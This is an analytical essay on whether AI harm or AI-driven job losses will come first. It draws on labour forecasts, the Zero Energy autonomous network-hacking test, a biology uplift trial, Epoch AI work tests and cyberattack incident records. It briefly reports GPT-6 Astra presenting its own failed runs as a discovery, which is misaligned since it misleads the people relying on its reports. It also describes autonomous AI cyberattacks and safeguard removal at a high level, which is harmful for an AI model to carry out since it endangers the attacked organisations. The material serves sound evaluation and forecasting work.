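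In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not worsened among workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude, Anthropic's model, to automate, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. McCrory's explanation was that AI's abilities remain uneven, and there is no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue for which Claude handles every task. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

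Amodei and McCrory could both turn out to be right, since McCrory's prediction ends in July 2027 and Amodei's window ends almost three years later. McCrory's comparison is also weakest for entry-level office jobs, where Amodei's warning is most specific. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first office job appears under no occupation, or under the café job they had as a student. Entry-level hiring could therefore fall a long way before unemployment rose in the exposed occupations.

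In September 2026 Anthropic published a set of economic scenarios. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, even very capable models will have little economic effect if nobody uses them, while fast adoption could put many people out of work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that growth from fast adoption might bring in enough tax to help those workers. The main unknown is therefore how fast people will adopt AI.

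### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) describes what very fast AI adoption might do. The small investment research firm published it on 22 February as "a scenario, not a prediction", written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, US unemployment is 10.2% by then and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the piece helped cause a real fall in share prices that week.

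In the scenario, companies replace office staff with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI. The displaced workers spend less, or take lower-paid jobs and push down wages there. Businesses that sell to consumers then lose revenue, so they cut more staff to protect their profits. A recession would normally slow investment, but companies keep investing in AI because it reduces their costs. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million, so its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall.

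Office workers matter so much here because they are often big spenders. Citrini Research estimates that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. Savings would hide the damage for two or three quarters.

Rajan thinks Citrini's timetable is too short. He notes in Chicago Booth's review that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. He can also imagine a worse outcome than Citrini's, in which a few AI companies dominate and charge high prices. The profits would go to very few people, while former office workers competed for jobs as gardeners and waiters. If competition kept AI cheap instead, firms would cut their prices and customers would have money left to spend elsewhere, which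 would create other jobs.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) turns the same spiral into a mathematical model, in which the result depends heavily on how fast AI spreads. Adoption follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off:

share of automatable tasks that firms have automated = *d* / (1 + e^(−κ(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *d* is the eventual ceiling on adoption, *t*₀ is the date when adoption reaches half that ceiling, and κ (kappa) is the speed. Adoption is fastest at *t*₀, when it grows by κ/4 of the ceiling per year. The table applies the curve to a hypothetical case in which firms eventually automate 17 million American jobs, a tenth of the labour force.

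| κ per year | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Jobs lost per month at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22 years | 71,000 |
| 0.5 | 9 years | 177,000 |
| 2 | 2 years | 708,000 |

A normal month has 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals. The slowest case would add only 4% to that number and might pass almost unnoticed. The fastest would add over 40% every month and would probably look like a severe recession.

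Esposito and Zhang (2026), who both work at the AI company micro1, reach a similar result with a different method in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. In their model, a sudden gain in AI's efficiency immediately cuts the hours that employers pay for by 4.6%. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent, and hours recover after about seven years. Existing firms can cut hours immediately, but a new product needs testing, approval and customers before it supports many jobs. The recovery depends heavily on new firms. From 1982 to 1998, as computers spread, new firms added an average of 2.78 million American jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net average of almost a million a year.

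Esposito and Zhang also point out that payroll statistics record job cuts promptly but are slow to record new kinds of work, so they can overstate displacement for years. Early figures would therefore favour the view that job losses come first, and later revisions might weaken that evidence.

### The four stages of "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of the view that all of AI's effects will take longer to arrive. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI would transform the economy and society over decades, even if the models kept improving quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed a great deal.

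*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure. For invention he uses benchmarks, for application studies of how much a product helps its users, and for early adoption surveys. Only economic indicators can measure adaptation, the stage when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. The table below follows an insurer that wants to replace its claims staff and a criminal who wants to shut down a port.

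| Stage | What slows it | Replacing claims staff | Attacking a port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers crowd into the same ideas | A model can assess a claim | A model can find flaws in software |
| Application | Products are less reliable than demonstrations | A product copes with real, messy claims | A tool works on real networks |
| Adoption | People need time to learn, and safety matters | Staff learn when to trust it | The criminal learns to use it |
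| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly | The insurer reorganises, settles who is liable for errors and cuts posts | Not needed |

Adaptation has usually taken longest. Tawil recounts that factories needed more than forty years to make full use of electricity, because owners had to redesign the factory floor around it. Reliability is a separate obstacle, because if a system is right 99% of the time and nobody can tell which 1% of its answers are wrong, someone may still have to check everything.

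Narayanan gives radiology as an example of a failed prediction. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades.

A criminal can skip the slowest stage, so the argument from adaptation does little to rule out an early cyberattack. It applies much better to infrastructure errors. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they need a different argument for safety. In a guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they base their economic argument on obstacles that better models can't remove. For safety, they argue that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that doing so isn't particularly hard. They also want societies to become more resilient, so that attacks and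 accidents do less damage.

They acknowledge that a reader can accept one half of their argument and reject the other. Someone who finds them convincing about jobs but not about safety should expect harm first.

Critics reply that AI may remove the obstacles itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the idea of systems that learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve their own installation problems. An insurer could hire such a system much as it hires a person, with less to reorganise. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because the effects could be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century systems, although the drawbacks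 of the delay are obvious.

### Berger's staggered disruption

In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026), who notes that he isn't an expert on AI, is "reasonably confident" that it won't cause persistent mass unemployment. By this he means unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer. He is equally confident that AI will cause large gross disruption, with falling wages and costly career changes for many people. He expects most of the change to happen inside jobs, as tasks and skills shift, and recessions to remain the main cause of high unemployment.

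Berger expects the whole process to take years and probably decades, as a long series of transitions at irregular intervals, some of them rapid. This differs a little from the smooth, slow change that people often associate with this view. The spacing of the transitions makes a large difference to the unemployment rate. Suppose ten occupations each shed 560,000 workers, as in the earlier customer service example, and each displaced worker needs a year to find another job. The unemployment rate would be only a third of a percentage point higher throughout if the cuts came one occupation at a time, a year apart, but it would jump by 3.3 points if all ten came together.

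So Berger's forecast is compatible with "jobs first" if a lasting fall in one occupation counts as disruption. It doesn't quite rule out a slump that meets the 2009–13 threshold either, because such a slump would be no worse than the one he uses as his yardstick, and he rules out only a longer one.

### The slow view in 2026

As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Total employment has changed little. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this, saying that fast progress in the models would not bring fast effects. But people who expect a sudden disruption later would also expect little change now. Esposito and Zhang found no relation between an industry's AI exposure and its job gains or losses up to early 2026, and they accept that this fits both their model and AI having no effect on payrolls.

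Many people can use AI without using it for much of their work. Anthropic (2025) stressed that 40% of American employees reported using AI at work, twice the share of two years before, and that AI reached in two years adoption rates that took the internet about five. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how long people use it and for what. An estimate in Narayanan's slides put AI's share of American working hours at only 0.5–3.5%, when about 40% of adults used it. Use also varies by sector, from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Among large companies, though, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that adoption had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, and was slow but accelerating outside the technology sector.

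Software engineering is a better test, because AI is most advanced there and few regulations limit its use. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into three stages: deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking and delivering it. AI has taken over much of the second stage. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents raised the amount of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%, which suggests that the other two stages still limit how much software is released. They expect demand for engineers to stay strong, because people want more software when it is cheaper.

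The evidence so far mostly supports them. Berger notes that software developers' share of American employment rose over the past year. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment in the field has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If growth remained that much slower from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 onwards, employment by early 2030 would be 20% lower than it would have been without AI. If that gap then lasted two years, it would roughly meet the lowest labour threshold, even though there might be more software engineers than ever. The study leaves out self-employment, so the real gap may be smaller.

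Keeping people in the outer layers is partly a matter of choice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can hold humans accountable through law and shared norms even if AI becomes good enough to work without them. That would slow job losses, but a competitor could gain by ignoring the norm, so the norm would probably need legal backing.

### What would count against each view

Amodei's warning would look badly wrong if unemployment were still near 4% in May 2030, although he could argue that the risk had been real, since he only said "could". Citrini Research's scenario includes dates that can be checked: about 1.7 unemployed people per job opening by October 2026, a recession by the second quarter of 2027, and 487,000 new claims for unemployment benefit in a week late that summer or in autumn. In June 2026 the real ratio was still about one to one, so the early part of the timetable looks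 too fast. Transformer suggests that a dramatic drop in investment in AI infrastructure would be an early sign that people had overestimated the danger of mass automation.

McCrory's position would look doubtful if unemployment began to rise faster in the occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Berger's main claim is harder to disprove, because mass unemployment would have to last longer than the slump of 2009–13. Even if it began tomorrow, nobody could show that he was wrong before the early 2030s.

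Narayanan and Kapoor admit in AI as Normal Technology that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same in turn. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to this. That judgement already looks dated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. This is movement towards recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't refute the thesis, which is about obstacles outside the laboratory.

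Mass layoffs of software engineers would be more direct evidence against their view, and so would companies routinely releasing critical software without human review. They call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI one of the most serious gaps in current knowledge. In one dataset they cite, code that AI wrote without supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that humans wrote alone. A company that laid off its reviewers to save money would be cutting jobs and making itself easier to attack at the same time.

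## What test results say about damage in the world

People on both sides of this argument cite test results. Those who expect harm first point to models that break into simulated networks, while those who expect job losses first point to models that finish a programmer's day of work in an evaluation. Neither result harms a company or puts anyone out of work, so how much it should change a forecast depends on what else has to happen before real harm or job losses occur.

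### Six steps from ability to recognised harm

The table lists the steps leading to an AI-run cyberattack that closes a large port and does more than $1 billion of damage. The probabilities are invented, and each applies only if all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | What has to happen | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | A model can carry out such an attack | 80% | 80% |
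| Use | Someone with a motive gets the model to try | 70% | 56% |
| Access | The attack reaches the port's systems | 70% | 39% |
| Failure of defences | Nobody stops it in time | 60% | 24% |
| Consequences | The damage exceeds $1 billion | 60% | 14% |
| Recognition | A court, regulator or investigator concludes that AI caused it | 70% | 10% |

Every step is more likely than not, but the whole chain has only about a 10% chance. The harm occurs at the fifth step, and the chance of getting that far is 14%. Recognition of the harm adds no damage, but it matters when comparing the dates on which institutions recognised harm and job losses.

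This method can also make a risk look too small. People who judge each step separately tend to set the probabilities of later steps too low. An attacker who has already reached a port's control systems is probably more capable than average, and so more likely to get past the remaining defences. Splitting one step into three also lowers the overall probability, unless the forecaster raises the probability of each step. The table also covers only one route to disaster. If three independent routes each had a 10% chance of leading to recognised harm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 27%.

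### The Zero Energy network

Most tests measure ability and at least partly leave out the other steps. For example, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which Britain's government-run AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026, describes how three OpenAI models tried to take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, this one had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

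| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who runs the AI Security Institute, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". In April, the institute reported that the best result on an easier, weakly defended network came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of its 32 steps on average.

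Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the model usually succeeds against this network. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5% of the time. But the model attacked the same network in every run, so the results give much less information about how it would do against others.

The test also made the attack easier in several ways, and each removes some of the difficulty from one step of the chain.

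The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which removes an obstacle from the "use" step. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on. A criminal with an ordinary subscription would first have to get around those safeguards. This protection may not last long, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the best open models score about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed ones did six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027. It may not hold, since the AI Security Institute warned that an earlier estimate of its own didn't predict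 whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in ability.

The test left out much of the "failure of defences" step because no security team was watching the network, although Zero Energy had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier networks. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give a real team time to notice the intruder and disconnect it. Real targets differ widely in how closely they are monitored. A large bank has security staff on duty all night, while many of the neglected firms that Murphy and Stone described have nobody to check alerts over the weekend.

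An error in the setup also gave the models more starting access than the institute intended. Real attackers have to get that access themselves, so the test made the "access" step easier by an unknown amount.

The "consequences" step was missing because nothing real depended on the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result is a big jump in ability, but doesn't show that users of the public version could break into a real company.

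The price also matters because cheap attempts make it more likely that somebody will try, and that they will try many times. In the earlier example from Murphy and Stone's argument, a small firm would pay a $50,000 ransom. At $168 per attempt, an attacker would break even if about one attempt in 300 succeeded, ignoring all other costs.

The institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets given only a broad goal. The rating describes what a model can do, so a model could hold it for years without anyone using it to cause damage.

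### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, researchers have tested a later step in the chain, whether a model's knowledge helps a person do the work. Models score well on written biology tests, but growing cells and handling tiny volumes of liquid also take manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by S. Z. Hong and colleagues at the research group Active Site, reports a randomised trial of help from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience.

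The trial ran from June to August 2025. All participants had safety training and lessons in using the models before the researchers divided them at random. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants then had 39 laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a full set of core tasks that together model making a virus from scratch.

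Four of the 77 people in the AI group managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four (P = 0.759).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Some results also suggest that AI helped with parts of the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group had more success in 16 of 17 comparisons, though the overall trend was not statistically significant. Many of these comparisons included the same people, so the 17 results are weaker evidence than 17 separate experiments would be.

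*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this trial and another from the same month, calls the two the most rigorous attempts so far to base estimates of this risk on evidence. That seems fair, but the trial is better evidence of the risk in summer 2025 than in December 2026. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and AI has improved enormously since then at tasks that researchers can measure. It is unclear whether AI has also become better at coaching a beginner through a failed experiment, because progress in software doesn't automatically carry over to laboratory work.

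The trial also leaves out people with years of laboratory training, who may matter most because they might need help with only one difficult step. A study of beginners can't show how much AI would help them. In estimating a 1% annual risk, Righetti assumed that AI could coach science graduates, who would start with more knowledge than most of the trial's participants. The null result is a much stronger reason to doubt that mid-2025 chatbots could quickly turn beginners into capable virologists than to doubt that current models could help a trained biologist.

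### From long tasks to whole jobs

Job losses depend on a similar series of steps. A model has to be able to do the work, an employer has to choose to use it, and the system needs access to the firm's files and software. Its use then has to clear legal and managerial checks that would keep a human in the job. People lose work only when the employer cuts jobs or stops filling them, and economists still have to establish that AI was the reason.

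The best-known measure of the first step is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. A four-hour horizon means the model has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, not that it can work unsupervised for half a day.

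The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three ordinary working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. This might suggest that AI could already replace many office workers.

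Results on less clear-cut tasks are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because software can check each answer, but they can't do the same for choosing a research topic, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. When Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in AI progress, it similarly found that the measures that had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics.

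Epoch AI has also tried to measure how well models do real work, by giving them tasks that its own employees do and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of staff. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, 65%. The researchers stress that 65% is still a failed task, because a manager would reject the work or send it back.

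Some of the mistakes would be embarrassing for an employee to make. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphics.

Newer models were available by November, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that none of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. An employer choosing between them by benchmark score would have missed the 17-point difference in the quality of their work.

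Still, AI may become useful to employers quite suddenly. Suppose a piece of work is acceptable only if it meets all ten of its requirements, and a model meets each one independently of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the work is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 97% | 74% |

Real requirements aren't independent, and some are much harder than others, so these figures don't predict what the models in Epoch AI's test would do. But they show why a model could improve for years with little effect on jobs and then become useful within a few months. Something like this has happened on a small scale at Epoch AI, where researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. They now partly automate that step in their daily work, but they didn't report any job losses as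 a result.

AI has improved fastest on tasks where success is easy to check, and hacking is closer to those tasks than most office work is. Test results are therefore probably a better guide to whether AI can break into a network than to whether it can take over an office job. This gives some support to the view that harm will come before job losses, but it applies only to the break-in and not to any damage that follows.

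### A flaw that nobody is known to have exploited

A dangerous discovery can also concern systems people already rely on. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

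The discovery began as a test finding but is now also an AI hazard. Zero Energy existed only for the test, but the weak algorithms protect real data, so someone who repeated the discovery could plausibly use it to do harm. It is not yet an incident, because nobody is known to have used the weaknesses against anyone. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to finish their own switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

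Unreleased models from two companies can find these flaws. It is much less certain who else can find them, how much work an attack would take, and whether banks, hospitals and governments will replace the algorithms before an attack. The announcement is a reason to raise the estimated risk, but it also gives defenders a warning. If they respond quickly enough, a discovery that looked alarming in December 2026 may never lead to any damage.

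### GPT-2 and the harm that didn't follow

OpenAI had withheld work for safety reasons once before, with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February 2019 the company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in stages. By August two researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy of the full model, so withholding the original no longer kept its abilities from the public. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

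GPT-2 could produce passages that many readers found believable. But the difficulty of writing lies had not been holding back the people who wanted to spread them. They could already write lies cheaply, and they still had to find an audience.

The case has limits as a precedent. Machine-written text is hard to recognise, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed, and the staged release may have given platforms time to prepare. Later models were far more useful to fraudsters, so the warning was arguably just early. But a warning that comes several years too early is still a poor guide to when harm will happen.

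### How far a test should move a forecast

If a test changes only the estimate of one step, the forecast should change in the same proportion. For example, doubling the estimated chance that a model has the ability doubles the estimated chance of the whole chain. The effect of a test result therefore depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

Suppose three people are forecasting whether an AI-run cyberattack will cause $1 billion in damage before 2029. They agree that if AI can break into a well-secured network on its own, the remaining steps have a combined chance of 20%. Before December they disagreed about whether AI could break in, but after reading about Zero Energy, all three put the chance that it can at 90%. They stop short of 100% because the test had no defenders and gave the AI extra access.

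| Estimate of ability before the test | Forecast before | Forecast after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 18% | 9 times as high |
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 1.8 times as high |
| 80% | 16% | 18% | 1.1 times as high |

The sceptic has to revise their forecast a lot, while the person who already expected such a result hardly changes theirs. If the low cost of the attack also led all three people to raise their estimate of the chance that someone would try it, say from 50% to 60%, their forecasts would rise by another fifth, to about 22%. To justify much higher forecasts, they would need evidence about defences and consequences, which this test didn't provide.

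The biology trial justifies a small change in the other direction. Suppose someone believed before the trial that mid-2025 models were equally likely to double a novice's chance of completing the tasks or to make no difference. A trial of this size would show no significant effect about 75% of the time if the models doubled that chance, and 95% of the time if they made no difference. The null result should therefore lower the probability of doubling from 50% to about 44%. It should change an estimate for current models even less.

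A result that follows an existing trend gives little reason to change a forecast. Anyone who assumed in March 2025 that METR's time horizon would double every four months would have expected about 32 hours by November 2026. The measured figure of up to 27 hours would not surprise them, even though it comes from a different set of tasks. Someone who had expected progress to stall would have much more reason to change their forecast.

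Better general ability also makes both harm and job losses more likely, so it can bring both forward without changing which comes first. A finding helps predict the order only if it bears more on one than the other. Zero Energy does to some extent, because it concerns attacks and offers no comparable evidence about office work. A test against an alert security team would be better evidence about damage, and a year-long trial of AI in a real claims department would be better evidence about jobs, especially if the insurer then reported how many people it still employed.

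## The harm recorded so far, by kind

Outside the laboratory, people have lost money, private data and sometimes their lives in events that involved AI. On one view, these losses already add up to large harm, but they are spread over so many frauds, breaches and deaths that no single event made it obvious.

The best numbers for this view come from fraud. The FBI counted $893 million in 2025 losses from complaints that mentioned AI, according to the news site PPC Land. If losses continued at that rate, the total since January 2025 passed $1 billion in mid-February 2026.

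A running total of small harms will eventually pass any threshold, and we could add up job losses in the same way. The $893 million lost to fraud equals a year's pay for about 22,000 people at $40,000 each, fewer than one in a hundred American customer service representatives. If AI kept that many people out of work for a year, the lost pay would match the fraud, and hardly anyone would notice. Counting small harms therefore doesn't settle which comes first unless we count small job losses too.

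### How an event gets into a database

Many counts of AI harm come from incident databases. The editors of the AI Incident Database collect news reports, many of them submitted by the public, and give each separate event a number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 entries they added from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months.

The editors add events when they find them, so the 36% rise doesn't show that AI harm grew by that much. The new entries include a wrongful arrest from 2021. At least 15 of the 148 are about Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked videos around the country's election, then searched the local press and worked backwards through older cases. Atherton warns that such clusters, including the batches of robotaxi and chatbot cases, partly reflect what the editors researched.

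Only 5 of the 148 entries are about economic harm, and some of those concern fuel prices or rents rather than jobs. This is not evidence that AI has had little effect on employment, because a database of events will nearly always contain more accidents and crimes than job losses, even if job losses do more damage. A crash has a date, a place and usually a news report, but editors have nothing to record when a firm leaves a post unfilled.

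Severity ratings are also unreliable. MIT runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently read the reports on 10 incidents and rated the severity of each under 10 types of harm. Across the 100 pairs of ratings, their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 1 against a 2.

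Several language models matched or beat that low level of agreement when the researchers compared them with the ratings that the reviewers settled on after discussion. The sample was tiny, but a different expert would probably have produced a noticeably different list of the tracker's "severe" incidents.

Another weakness of the OECD's incident monitor is that AI writes its news summaries. The summary in OECD's *AI Accelerates Cybersecurity Threats and Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) attributes a surge in data breaches to hackers' use of AI, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. But the explanation of the label, just below, treats Mythos as a potential danger because nobody had yet reported actual harm from it. A reader who saw only the summary would think an AI incident had happened, when the explanation describes an AI hazard.

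Money figures can mislead in the same way. The AI Incident Database lists $4 billion of fraud attempts that Microsoft stopped in the year to April 2025. Nobody lost that money, and the sum is more than four times the AI-linked losses the FBI counted for 2025.

These databases can still show that a kind of harm exists. They are also more reliable for very large events than for small ones, because journalists would be unlikely to miss a billion-dollar attack or an accident that killed 50 people. They might not learn, however, that AI was involved.

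### Cyberattacks

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. It listed 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026. The last column counts those in which AI carried out some of the attack itself, either alone or with a human in charge.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
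| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The site's editors grade the evidence that attackers used AI. They class 146 cases as "confirmed", meaning the victim, a government, the main investigator or the company behind the model said AI was used and had evidence such as recovered prompts. They grade another 110 as "strong", meaning a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI, for example from the style of the code. The other 33 are only suspected.

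The confirmed cases include failed attempts that did no damage, such as one in 2024 in which someone imitated the voice of the chief executive of LastPass, a password company. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. The editors stress that they count what somebody noticed and wrote up, so part of the growth may come from closer attention. The share of attacks in which AI did some of the work rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. That is probably better evidence of a real change, although such attacks also make better news stories.

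Even a successful cyberattack may cause harm that is hard to value in dollars. Chinese hackers used Anthropic's Claude in an espionage campaign, which the OECD's monitor classed as an incident in November 2025 because they had broken into organisations. According to the OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), AI automated 80–90% of the tactical work. But spies usually want a victim's systems to keep running, so a technically impressive campaign can cause far less than $1 billion in damage.

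Officials became more worried in late 2026. On 24 November, the NCSC announced a rise in attacks that had begun in September. Experts still hadn't seen the rise on 3 November, when Martin reported on the agency's annual review, so it apparently took about two months to become clear even to them.

The FBI then warned on 5 December of attacks on governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the attackers use software that splits a goal into steps, runs hacking tools and chooses the next step based on the results. Humans still choose the targets. Much of the warning was about ARTEX, a free tool for testing a network's security that attackers began using within weeks of its release in July.

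ARTEX was no longer available on GitHub after 8 October, but copies kept spreading. By late November, researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers. Martin noted that ARTEX was also reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

The FBI named no victims and gave no count of attacks. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, but did not distinguish attempts from break-ins. The security firm CrowdStrike tied ARTEX to a Chinese group's campaign against more than 200 organisations, in which the attackers planted malware at nine. Microsoft described a separate campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state sometimes gained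 privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

Large failures during such a period are not necessarily due to AI. Widespread outages disrupted American services that autumn, including systems at Microsoft and the National Security Agency. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that officials blamed most of them on technical faults rather than attacks.

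Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, up from 303 in all of September, or about 10 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). It received 2,094 reports from April to mid-October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

The surge is real, but these reports cover breaches of every kind, with and without AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of them to AI tools but doesn't measure the share, so how much of the surge is due to AI is a guess. The number of reports can also exceed the number of attacks, because dozens of customers may each have to report the same break-in at their cloud provider. The total of 260 million people affected, twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once. On the other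 hand, the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

None of these warnings includes an estimate of damage in money or lives. Cyberattacks show the clearest growth in activity of any kind of harm, but information about the damage they do is among the poorest.

### Fraud and impersonation

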